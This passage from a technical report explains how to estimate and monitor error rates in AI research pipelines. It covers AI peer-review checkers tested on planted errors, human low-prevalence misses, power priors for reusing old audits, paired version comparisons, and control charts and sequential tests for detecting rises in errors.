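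*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, running twelve reviewing systems on 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, with 357 planted errors. The table shows the share of planted errors that five of the systems found. The short prompt is one sentence asking for a referee report, and the detailed prompt gives full checking instructions.

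| Checker | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, machine learning | Citation errors, astrophysics | Citation errors, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 22.2% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 18.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% | 26.7% | 60.0% |
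| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 46.7% | 53.3% |

Skepthical, the researchers' own system, has to retrieve and read the cited papers, which probably explains its lead on astrophysics citations. Claude Code could have retrieved papers too, but never did. For machine learning citations, the models seem to have learned enough of the literature to recognise many false ones without looking them up.

With the same model and tools, a different prompt more than doubled Claude Code's sensitivity in both fields. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that asking two weaker models to verify the paper under review raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. The choice of model matters as much. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The same Gemini model found 55.2% of the SPOT proof errors,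 so a checker's sensitivity in one test is weak evidence of its sensitivity in another.

Most of the twelve systems had a "false-positive rate" below 10%, but this is the share of their flags on unaltered papers that were clearly false. The correction cannot use this rate for 1 − c, which is the share of correct claims that a checker flags. AI judges also decided what counted as a detection, and a human checked their verdicts for only one paper. None of the systems used GPT-6 Astra or other models of its generation, so the best detection rates may now be higher.

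### People miss rare errors

Human checkers have a different weakness. They miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target. They missed 7% of targets when a target was present in half of the searches, and 30% when one was present in 1% of them.

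Experts are affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in that session.

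Earlier studies consistently found that when targets are rare, people start to demand more evidence before they report one, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). They therefore miss more targets but usually raise fewer false alarms. They do not seem to become worse at telling targets from everything else. In several of the studies reviewed, the effect appeared only when people learned after each case whether they had been right, probably because this feedback taught them how rare the targets were.

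Checking a research claim is different from searching an image, so the effect may be larger or smaller. If it is similar, a person checking claims from an improving pipeline will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, and the reported error rate will fall faster than the true one. A test in which half the claims are wrong will also overstate the share of errors that person catches in ordinary work. Mixing a few claims already known to be right or wrong into the normal workload, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, gives a more realistic estimate of that share.

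Checkers may also accept a false claim because it is well phrased and has a citation. The image experiments cannot measure this, and it is unclear how many errors get through this way. Deference to another checker's verdict is easier to prevent. The people who labelled examples for *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* could see the AI judge's verdict on their form, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls labels towards the verdict. This makes the judge look more accurate than it is, so people settling claims for an adjudicated set should not see the checker's verdict until they have decided.

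### Testing the checker on settled claims

Before comparing error rates from two periods, a laboratory should run both checkers on the same adjudicated set. If their sensitivity or specificity differs, some of the change in the reported rate is due to the checking. The laboratory can then correct both rates or, if it saved the claims from the old audit, have the new checker judge them. Rejudging the old claims avoids the unstable subtraction used in the correction, but still assumes the checker is equally good on old and new claims.

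Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a continuous version of this for AI products in which an AI judge scores the output. The current judge regularly rescores a set of human-labelled items. The items and labels never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method correctly identified that the judge had changed in all 60 runs.

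A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify, because it lowered the product's scores and could set off the alarm for a worse product first. Li's rule therefore still attributes the drop to the judge if the labelled items show a change within a set number of further items. With that number set to 300, the rule was right in 110 of 120 runs. On a second dataset, where the stricter prompt changed the scores more, it was right in all 240 runs.

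The method works only while the labelled items resemble the claims being audited. A checker's overall sensitivity is an average over the kinds of error in the work it checks, so it changes when the mix of errors changes. In astrophysics, Claude Code with the detailed prompt found 91.1% of the planted numerical errors but only 26.7% of the citation errors. Suppose a pipeline makes 100 errors of each kind, and an update removes 90 of the numerical ones. The number of errors falls by 45%, from 200 to 110, but the number caught falls by about 70%, from 118 to 36, because most of the remaining errors are citation errors, which the checker usually misses. An adjudicated set with equal numbers of both kinds would still give a sensitivity of 59%, although the checker's sensitivity to the pipeline's actual errors had fallen to 33%.

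Recording error types helps only if the categories are narrow enough. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could detect false citations in legal writing. The models caught nearly all the citations to the wrong case. When a citation named the right case but the wrong passage, they caught between 36.5% and 60.6% of the hardest examples from court opinions.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in 10 papers, warns that planted errors may not resemble the mistakes people make, and that nobody knows how common each kind of real mistake is. The same is true of errors planted in AI-written research.

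A checker's error rates may also differ between two models' answers to the same questions. Fiedler used Mistral Large to judge how two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions. The value of s + c − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and applying the same correction to both models widened that gap to 33 points.

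Fiedler started from human labels on a sample of each model's own answers and used the judge's verdicts only to refine the estimate. This correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. After a model update, a laboratory therefore needs to settle a new random sample of claims from the new model's output. The sample should include claims the checker passed, because those it flagged cannot show how many errors the checker missed.

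## How much an old audit is worth after a change

Suppose the laboratory that found 6 errors in 300 claims changes its pipeline and finds 3 errors in 60 claims from the new configuration. The error rate appears to have risen from 2% to 5%, but the new sample is small. If the rate had stayed the same, 60 claims picked at random from all 360 would include at least 3 of the 9 errors about 18% of the time.

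The laboratory could count the old audit in full and pool the samples, which gives 2.5%, or discard it and report 5%. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, is close to the second option. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that the standard accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think this may be too strict, because a small change rarely makes a system much less reliable. They consider the old record still relevant, "but a little less so", and the hard part is estimating how much less.

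### Counting an old claim as part of a new one

The power prior, which the statisticians Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, counts each old observation as a fixed fraction of a new one. It is a Bayesian method, so it starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each error rate is before the new data arrive. The old audit found 6 wrong claims and 294 right ones. If the true error rate is p, the probability of that result is proportional to p⁶(1 − p)²⁹⁴. The method raises this expression to a power a between 0 and 1, which is equivalent to having 6a wrong claims and 294a right ones. With a = 0.2, the 300 old claims count as 60, with 1.2 errors among them.

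Medical statisticians use the power prior to include weighted data from an earlier trial in the analysis of a later one. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* explains that the weight is normally at most 1 because it seldom makes sense for old data to count for more than new.

The example also needs a starting point for a laboratory with no data at all. A uniform prior treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, which has the same effect as adding one wrong claim and one right one. The estimated rate is then

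(3 + 6a + 1) / (60 + 300a + 2)

| Weight on the old claims | Old claims count as | Estimated error rate | 95% interval | Probability that the rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2.8% | 1.3% to 4.7% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 60 | 4.3% | 1.4% to 8.5% | 30% |
| 0 | 0 | 6.5% | 1.8% to 13.7% | 64% |

The last estimate is above the 5% error rate in the new sample because the uniform prior adds the equivalent of one error, which noticeably raises the rate among 60 claims.

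The weight given to the old audit largely determines the conclusion drawn from the same 360 claims. If the laboratory's limit is 5%, the new configuration is almost certainly acceptable at full weight, but more likely than not too unreliable to use at zero weight.

### What could justify a weight

The 60 new claims contain very little information about the weight, so the laboratory would learn little by treating it as another unknown and seeing which values fit best. The probability of finding exactly 3 errors in them is 10.9% with a weight of 1 and 13.6% with a weight of 0.2, so the result is weak evidence for either weight over the other.

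*ANPP* (2024) cites a proof that if the old and new data differ at all, the estimated weight on the old data shrinks to zero as data accumulate. As the title of *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) suggests, the estimated weight never reaches 1, even when the two datasets agree perfectly.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the best weight for one particular purpose, predicting the new observations. His measure of success, log-loss, penalises a forecast for giving a low probability to what actually happened. For right-or-wrong claims, with N old claims, an old error rate e and a new one e′, the best weight is approximately

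a = 1 / (1 + 2ND), where D = e ln(e/e′) + (1 − e) ln((1 − e)/(1 − e′))

D measures how far apart the two rates are. The old audit is worth as much as auditing aN new claims, and aN is at most 1/(2D), however large N is. The table applies the formula to an old error rate of 2%.

| True rate after the change | Best weight for 300 old claims | What 300 old claims are worth | What unlimited old claims are worth |
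|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 300 new claims | No limit |
| 2.5% | 0.75 | 226 | 909 |
| 3% | 0.46 | 139 | 257 |
| 4% | 0.21 | 62 | 79 |
| 5% | 0.12 | 36 | 41 |

These values are rough. The formula works best when the old data, after discounting, still contain a fair number of errors, and Reznik's numerical checks used rates between 20% and 50%. Still, the values suggest that the 0.2 in the example is about the right weight if the error rate has doubled.

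This is circular, because the formula needs a guess about the size of the change to set the weight, and the laboratory is trying to find out whether the rate has doubled. Reznik argues that a crude guess is good enough, since even a weight twice as large as the best one makes predictions only slightly worse. He also suggests estimating D from the differences between several earlier studies, which for a pipeline would mean audits of several earlier versions.

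Large errors in the weight greatly increase the loss. In one of Reznik's examples, the old rate is 30%, the new one is 50%, and there are 1,000 old observations. Counting them in full gives a total loss of 67.4 on his scale, compared with 3.2 at the best weight.

Two of his other results simplify the work. Counting all the old claims at a reduced weight is better than keeping a random subset at full weight. The weight also doesn't need to keep falling as new claims come in, because the new claims dilute the old ones. After 600 new claims, an old audit worth 60 new claims makes up only 9% of the total. This second result assumes that the new error rate is constant, so it fails if the rate is still drifting.

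A laboratory that can't justify a single weight can try several, as *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* suggests. If every plausible weight leads to the same decision, the choice doesn't matter. In the example, the decision depends on the weight, so the laboratory needs either more new claims or some knowledge of how much its pipeline usually changes.

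### Versions that vary around a common mean

A hierarchical model assumes that each version of the pipeline has its own error rate and that these rates are scattered around a common mean. A forecast of the next version's error rate from the old audit can then be off both because of chance in which claims were sampled and because the two versions' error rates differ.

Suppose the mean is 2% and the rates of individual versions typically differ from it by 1.5 percentage points. If the laboratory's 300 claims came from many different versions, they would estimate the common mean, and the typical error in predicting the next version would be

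√( e(1 − e)/n + τ² )

where n is the number of claims and τ is the spread between versions. With these numbers, the error is about 1.7 points. Checking 3,000 old claims would reduce it only to 1.52, and no number of old claims could bring it below 1.5, because they contain no information about how the next version will differ from the mean.

An ordinary audit does worse because all its claims come from one version, whose error rate also differs from the mean. This adds a second τ² under the square root. The error becomes 2.3 points for 300 claims and never falls below 2.1, however many claims are checked. For estimating the next version's error rate, those 300 claims are about as useful as 38 claims from that version.

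Dividing 38 by 300 gives a power-prior weight of about 0.13, which makes the estimate in the example 4.8%. The two methods are closely related. *ANPP* describes how Chen and Ibrahim worked out the relationship in 2006, which lets researchers calculate the weight from a known spread between studies.

The spread is hard to estimate from a few audits. If a laboratory audited five versions and observed a spread of 1.5 points, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.3 points, even if each audit were perfectly accurate. Sampling error also adds to the observed spread. Five audits of 300 claims each would typically show a spread of about 0.8 points even if every version had an error rate of exactly 2%.

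The second-hand error rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (1.1%, 1.5% and 0.8%) have a standard deviation of only about 0.35 percentage points. If the laboratory's pipeline varied that little, its 300 old claims would be worth about 220 new ones instead of 38. But three figures without error margins are a weak basis for choosing between 220 and 38.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) raises two objections to hierarchical models, which engineers have used for safety systems in the nuclear industry. The assessor has to state prior beliefs about the mean and the spread, which few people can do with confidence. It is also hard to show that software systems are similar enough to belong in one group. A laboratory would have the same trouble with its own changes. Its last five might include four small revisions and one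 new model, and the spread among the small revisions would be a poor guide to the effect of another new model.

### Running both versions on the same tasks

A paired comparison avoids most of these assumptions. The laboratory runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and judges only the answers that differ. If both versions give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so the task doesn't affect the difference between their error rates.

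In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions with one right answer each, the old and new versions disagree on 40. Experts find that the new version corrected 10 old errors, introduced 25 new ones and replaced 5 wrong answers with different wrong answers. The error rate has risen by (25 − 10)/1,000, or 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.7 points. If the versions were equally reliable, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur only about one time in 60.

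The experts would have to judge about 3,100 claims to measure the change that precisely with two separate random samples. Separate samples must be this large because one may happen to contain harder questions than the other. In a paired comparison, both versions answer the same questions, so the questions' difficulty cancels out.

With an old error rate of 2% and a disagreement rate of 4%, counting the 40 disagreements without judging them would only have put the new error rate between 2% and 6%, by the limits derived earlier for changed answers. Judging them gives an estimate of about 3.5%.

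The old audit is still useful here because the comparison measures the change in the error rate but not its level, since it leaves out errors that both versions make in the same words. Adding the comparison's 1.5 points to the old audit's 2% gives an estimated error rate of 3.5%. This estimate is about as precise as a fresh audit of 340 claims, provided the questions resemble the claims in the old audit.

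This saves only experts' time, because the laboratory still needs both versions' answers to all 1,000 questions. The experts should not know which version gave which answer. Variation between runs also adds disagreements unrelated to the update. These tend to cancel out, but they widen the interval, and the experts still have to judge them.

When the outputs are full research reports, a paired comparison can cover only the claims that appear in both versions' reports, so the laboratory has to sample the rest separately.

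### When the new version is thought to be better

Laboratories usually update a pipeline because they expect it to improve, and it seems reasonable to give that expectation some weight. Littlewood and colleagues worked out how much weight it can have in safety-critical software, such as a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. They measure reliability as the probability that a system fails on a random demand. For a research pipeline, the equivalent is the probability that a random claim is wrong.

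In their simplest case, the assessor knows the old error rate e and has confidence c that the new system is no worse. If that belief is right, the new rate is at most e. If it is wrong, nothing in the stated beliefs rules out a system that fails every time. The expected error rate of the new system can therefore be as high as

ce + (1 − c) = 1 − c(1 − e)

If an old audit found an error rate of 2%, the worst case after a change is 2% with complete confidence that the rate still holds, 3.0% with 99% confidence, 6.9% with 95% and 11.8% with 90%. Most of the increase comes from the small chance that the new version is disastrous.

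Most laboratories would soon notice a pipeline that got every claim wrong, so these figures are too pessimistic for them. If a laboratory were sure it would notice any error rate above 10%, 95% confidence would give a worst case of 2.4%. But it would need evidence that it would notice, and the 2.4% depends heavily on that assumption.

Testing can provide some of the evidence. In one example, Littlewood and colleagues assume 99% confidence that the old system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, and 90% confidence that the new system is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case failure rate of the new system is 11%. After 10 tests without a failure it is 0.5%, and after 1,000 it is just over 0.1%. It never falls below 0.1%, however many tests the system passes, because the new system is assumed only to be no worse than the old one.

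These results assume that the new system passes every test. A reactor protection system may do that, but a research pipeline with a 2% error rate has only a 0.2% chance of getting 300 claims in a row right.

High confidence that a new system is no worse than the old one can reduce the amount of testing needed, but moderate confidence can increase it. In another of their examples, complete confidence that the new system was no worse, together with 100,000 tests without a failure, supported a claim that would have taken about 175,000 tests by a standard calculation that ignores the old system. With 90% confidence, the method needed 100,000 tests to support a weaker claim, for which the standard calculation needed only about 40,000. The method is deliberately cautious, so it assumes the worst case that the remaining 10% of doubt allows.

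Their most surprising result is that a laboratory certain its new version is no worse can still be too optimistic if it reuses its beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one, though doing so may seem cautious. Suppose the old error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, and the new version would turn the 20% into 5% and leave the 1% alone. The laboratory checks 20 new claims and finds no errors. If it reuses the old beliefs, it nearly rules out the 20%, and its estimate falls to 1.3%. With the correct beliefs, the estimate is 2.2%, because a 5% error rate often produces 20 right claims in a row and is therefore harder to rule out with a small test than a 20% rate.

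The argument depends on c, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had estimated it. They suggest 0.5 as a cautious value for bug fixes, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. That would give the laboratory a worst case of 51%. Sheng and Lu's comparison of model versions suggests a higher value, because accuracy rose in 29 of 30 combinations of update and benchmark. But none of those models started with an error rate anywhere near 2%. The update equation implies that a pipeline with few errors to fix is more likely to get worse, so 29 out of 30 is probably too high a value of c for the laboratory.

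Negative flips, cases that the old system got right and the new one gets wrong, cause a deeper problem for some versions of the argument. Salako and colleagues describe a case where confidence in an improvement can be very high, because engineers add an independent safety monitor to an existing system. The old system would also have failed on every demand that the new one fails on, so nobody needs to know the mix of demands to conclude that the new system is at least as reliable.

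A model update has no such guarantee. All five ordinary updates in Sheng and Lu's study turned some right answers into wrong ones on every benchmark. The average error rate can still fall, but whether it does depends on the mix of claims. Suppose an update lowers the error rate on citations from 4% to 2% and raises the rate on numbers from 1% to 2%. For users who check equal shares of each, the overall rate falls from 2.5% to 2%. For users whose claims are 80% numbers, it rises from 1.6% to 2%.

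If a laboratory adds a final check to its pipeline that can only remove claims from a report, the check cannot introduce a wrong claim. The error rate falls as long as the removed claims are wrong more often than average. A check that rewrites claims can raise the error rate, because it can replace a right number with a wrong one.

The same mathematics applies when a system's surroundings change but the system does not. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which engineers reused in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that conditions would be no more demanding. A laboratory makes a similar assumption when it moves a pipeline to a new field and expects the questions to be no harder.

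A very good old record can make the new version harder to approve. In numerical examples by Salako and colleagues, confidence in the new system rose as the old system's failure-free record grew to around 500 million runs, then began to fall as the record grew longer. The beliefs assumed in the examples allowed that a nearly perfect old system could have a much worse successor, and the longer record gave that possibility more weight.

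### Some conclusions expire sooner than others

An audit usually produces more than an error rate. The laboratory may also learn which kinds of claim go wrong, how long experts take to check them, and whether readers notice the errors. A change can invalidate one of these findings and leave the others intact.

In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) selected 40 empirical studies of AI models that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, and measured the age of the newest model in each. The median age at publication was 281 days overall, 395 for journal articles and 56 for preprints. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one model already had a public successor in the same family. Only three had clearly rerun any of their tests on a newer model.

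Iacono chose the studies to cover a wide range of topics, so the figures do not describe AI research in general. He was also the only person who coded the studies, with extensive help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Despite its title, the paper does not estimate a rate of decay, and a result's age alone does not show that it is wrong.

More usefully, he proposes judging each conclusion separately. The conclusions he expects to expire fastest are accuracy figures, rankings, statements about what AI can or cannot do, and descriptions of how a product behaves, such as how often it refuses a request. Patterns of error may outlast the scores. Findings about people and institutions, such as how much they trust a system, often last longer still, although they too can depend on the model. Nobody has yet tested this classification.

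The laboratory's 2% error rate would be among the first results to stop holding. An update might not change the finding that interpretations are wrong more often than numbers, or the estimate of how many hours an expert needs per claim. Even if the old audit is worth only 38 newly checked claims for estimating the error rate, it can still help the laboratory decide which kinds of claim to sample most heavily and how much expert time to budget.

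For conclusions that matter and are likely to change, Iacono recommends a "sentinel bridge", in which researchers rerun a small set of cases on the new model. They choose the cases in advance for their power to change the conclusion, such as difficult questions, known failures and results close to a decision threshold. This takes less work than a full rerun and could quickly show that an old conclusion no longer holds. But because the cases are not a random sample, the share that fail is not an error rate, and Iacono leaves open whether these small sets can predict the result of a full rerun.

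## Control charts and sequential tests for a changing error rate

A laboratory can rely less on an old audit after a change it knows about, but its pipeline can also change without notice, for example when a provider introduces a serving bug or a search index stops covering a journal. To see whether such changes affect the error rate, the laboratory has to keep checking claims and decide each week whether chance could explain the latest errors. Factories have handled the same problem for a century with methods known as statistical process control.

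### Bad luck and special causes

*A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) traces these methods to 1924, when Walter Shewhart turned a series of statistical tests into a chart for an AT&T factory. The chart separates two sources of variation. *Understanding and managing variation* (Bowen and Neuhauser, 2013) calls the random variation in a stable process common-cause variation. Special-cause variation comes from something outside the process.

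If a pipeline usually gets one claim in 50 wrong, two errors in 50 in one week are probably common-cause variation. Ten errors probably have a special cause, such as a broken search tool. An engineer who rewrites the prompt after every slightly bad week is reacting to chance, and each rewrite may change the error rate of a pipeline that had nothing wrong with it.

To set up a chart, the user collects results during a baseline period in which the process seems stable, then calculates their average and the control limits, which should contain nearly all results as long as nothing changes. The user then plots each new result and looks for a special cause when one falls outside the limits.

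### Fifty claims a week

The usual chart for a share of faulty items is the p-chart. Its upper limit is three standard errors above the baseline rate p:

p + 3√( p(1 − p) / n )

Suppose the laboratory takes 2% as its baseline and checks 50 random claims a week. The standard error is 1.98 percentage points, so the upper limit is about 7.9%. Three errors in a week (6%) are within the limit, but four (8%) trigger a signal.

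The standard measure of a control chart's performance is its average run length. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* (Inadomi, Singh and colleagues, 2020) defines this as the average number of periods before the chart signals. It should be long when nothing has changed, because any signal is then a false alarm, and short once the process has worsened.

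At a true error rate of 2%, the chance of four or more errors among 50 claims is 1.8%, so a false alarm occurs about once every 56 weeks. If the rate doubles to 4%, the chance rises to 13.9%, and the chart takes about seven weeks on average to signal, roughly as long as a leading model has typically stayed in the lead. About one time in ten, the delay exceeds 15 weeks.

Checking 200 claims a week would cut the average delay to less than four weeks and make false alarms rarer, but it would take four times as much work.

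The three-standard-error rule suits measurements that follow a normal distribution, where only about one result in 740 would exceed the upper limit by chance. With so few errors per week, the chance here is one in 56. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, a statistical software manual, describes limits based on a chosen probability instead. If the laboratory set the alarm at five errors in a week instead of four, false alarms would come about once in six years, but the chart would take 20 weeks on average to detect a doubling of the error rate.

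The lower limit would be below zero, so the chart has none, and even a week with no errors cannot show that the pipeline has improved.

### Adding up the evidence

A p-chart judges each week separately. If the laboratory finds 1, 2, 3, 1 and 3 errors in five successive weeks, it has found 10 errors in 250 claims, or 4%, but no single week triggers a signal. The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries evidence forward from week to week. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gives the form common in quality control, which for weekly error counts is

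Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − k)

Here Xₜ is the number of errors in week t, S is the running score, which starts at zero, and k is a reference value. The laboratory expects 1 error a week at a rate of 2% and 2 errors at 4%. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends a reference value halfway between the normal level and the level the chart should detect, so k is 1.5. The chart signals when S reaches a limit, here 3.

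| Week | Errors in 50 claims | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 1.5, raised to zero | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 + 3 − 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.0 + 1 − 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 + 3 − 1.5 | 3.0, signal |

The score never goes below zero. Without that rule, a long run of good weeks would build up a large negative score, and a later rise in errors would have to cancel it before the chart could signal.

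The same chart can also work claim by claim. For each claim, the laboratory adds the logarithm of how much more probable the result is at a 4% error rate than at 2%. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* sets out these weights for surgical outcomes. With the laboratory's rates they are

- ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693 for a wrong claim
- ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206 for a right one

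One wrong claim therefore offsets about 34 right ones. For a week of 50 claims, these weights give a reference value of 1.44, so 1.5 is a convenient approximation.

The next table compares p-charts and CUSUMs with similar false-alarm rates. The CUSUM figures assume that the score is at zero when the error rate rises.

| Rule | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to detect a rise to 4% | Average weeks to detect a rise to 10% |
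|---|---|---|---|
| p-chart, signal at 4 errors | 56 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| CUSUM, limit of 3 | 56 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| p-chart, signal at 5 errors | 312 | 20 | 1.8 |
| CUSUM, limit of 5 | about 300 | 9.5 | 2.0 |

If the laboratory accepts one false alarm a year, the CUSUM detects a doubling of the error rate only a week and a half sooner than the p-chart. If it accepts only one every six years, the CUSUM takes less than half as long as the p-chart. For a sudden jump to 10%, the p-chart is slightly faster, since one very bad week is enough to trigger it.

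### Moving averages and gaps between errors

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which dates from 1959, plots a smoothed error rate. With pₜ as the error rate in week t, the average is

Zₜ = λpₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁

If λ is 0.2, the latest week has a weight of 20%, the week before has 16%, and earlier weeks have progressively less. The smoothing reduces the standard error by two-thirds, so the upper limit settles at about 4.0% instead of 7.9%. Starting from 2%, the five weeks in the example would bring the average to 3.5%, and one more week with three errors would take it just over the limit.

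Inadomi and colleagues compared these charts on a problem with similarly low rates. Urologists in Michigan wanted to know when a medical practice was ordering too many unnecessary bone scans for men with prostate cancer. The researchers simulated a practice with 26 relevant patients a quarter, in which the rate of unnecessary scans rose from 5.9% to 11.4%. They set each chart to a 10% chance of a false alarm over five years.

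| Chart | Average quarters to signal |
|---|---|
| p-chart | 23.0 |
| CUSUM, by quarter | 7.2 |
| CUSUM, by patient | 6.7 |
| EWMA | 5.5 |

Even the fastest chart needed over a year, and the p-chart needed almost six years. Inadomi and colleagues preferred the EWMA partly because it shows something close to the actual rate, while a CUSUM score means little to an untrained reader. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) reports that clinical teams seldom use control charts, partly because they are unsure which one to choose.

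When errors are rare, the laboratory can also plot the number of claims between one error and the next, on what is called a g-chart. Benneyan (2008) recommends this in *Design use and performance of control charts for improvement*. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* points out that a g-chart does not restart at arbitrary dates such as the end of a month.

A g-chart is good at showing improvements that a p-chart cannot. At an error rate of 2%, only about one error in 430 would be followed by 300 correct claims in a row, so a run that long suggests that the rate has fallen. A short gap between errors is much weaker evidence that the rate has risen, because when the rate doubles, the share of errors followed immediately by another error rises only from 2% to 4%.

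### Tests that allow constant looking

Instead of using a chart, the laboratory might compare all its new claims with the old audit every week, using an ordinary statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. That 5% applies only to a single test. If the laboratory repeats the test ten times as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and if it keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm is eventually certain. Dividing the 5% among all the planned tests keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, but makes each test much less likely to detect a real change.

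Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a test that remains valid however often somebody looks at it. A control chart limits how frequently false alarms occur, while their method limits the chance that one ever occurs. For a research pipeline, it would work as follows:

1. From the old audit, calculate an upper confidence limit for the old error rate.
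2. Choose a tolerance, which is the largest increase that is not worth an alarm.
3. As experts judge new claims, keep recalculating a lower confidence limit for the new error rate, using a formula that holds at every sample size at once.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit for the new rate is higher than the upper limit for the old one plus the tolerance.

The alarm responds only to an increase in errors, so harmless changes don't trigger it. The label-free tests that compare a model's outputs or token probabilities can be much quicker, but they can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried an existing method that looks for any departure from the original data. In their simulations, sharp changes were the only ones it detected consistently, and it behaved similarly whether a slow drift was harmful or not.

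The guarantee makes the test much slower to detect a change. Suppose the laboratory wants at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm and allots half of that to each confidence limit. With 6 errors in 300 claims, the upper limit for the old rate is 4.3%. If the true rate then rises from 2% to 4%, the test will probably never raise an alarm, even with no tolerance and however many new claims the experts check. This is reasonable, because 6 errors in 300 claims are consistent with an old rate of 4%.

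A larger baseline helps, but only slowly. With 20 errors in 1,000 claims, the upper limit falls to 3.07%, which is below 4%. Raising the alarm then takes, on average, at least ln(1/0.025)/D new claims, where D is the distance between 4% and 3.07% on the measure used earlier to weight old audits. This minimum is about 2,800 claims, or more than a year at 50 a week.

When the error rate may drift, the method tracks the average rate since monitoring began, which adds another delay. If the rate was 2% for the first 40 weeks and has been 4% since, the average takes another 40 weeks to reach 3%. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a standard remedy of starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. False alarms will then occur eventually, but if each test has a false-alarm chance of δ, the average wait for one is at least 1/δ steps. With a new test each week and a δ of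 1%, that is at least 100 weeks. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) uses a related method and finds that the expected delay is shorter for larger increases in errors.

The laboratory can also replace the old error rate with a fixed limit, such as 5%, and raise an alarm when the lower bound on the new rate exceeds that limit. This removes the uncertainty about the baseline, but the laboratory has to decide what error rate it can accept.

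### Clustered errors and late verdicts

The calculations for the charts, like those for an audit's confidence interval, assume that claims are independent. They also assume that experts judge claims promptly, which is unlikely in research.

Suppose the 50 claims each week come from two reports of 25 claims, and errors within a report are correlated with a ρ of 0.1, as in the earlier example of the design effect. The average error rate is still 2%, but four or more errors now occur by chance about once in 11 weeks instead of once in 56, because one bad report can supply all of them. The laboratory could multiply the standard error by the square root of the design effect, but this would raise the limit to about 13%. It would then take seven errors to exceed the limit, so a real increase would be harder to detect.

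As with an audit, it is better to spread the sample over many reports. Chang and Ghafariasl describe a similar remedy for factory measurements that resemble their neighbours, keeping only about one in ten. They warn that this slows the reaction by the same factor. They also suggest forecasting each result from the previous ones and charting the differences between forecast and result.

Late verdicts add to the detection delay. If experts need three months to reproduce an analysis, a chart that takes seven weeks to detect a doubling of the error rate will signal about 20 weeks after it happened. The test of Podkopaev and Ramdas accepts verdicts that arrive late and in batches, so its guarantee still holds, but late verdicts delay its alarm just as much. The laboratory should plot errors by the date the pipeline made the claim, and add each week to the chart only after experts have judged that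 week's whole sample, because a partial sample will mostly contain claims that are quick to check.

An automated checker can reduce the delay when expert time is scarce. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many machine verdicts with a few true answers. In its simplest form, their estimate is

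machine rate on unjudged claims + (true rate − machine rate) on judged claims

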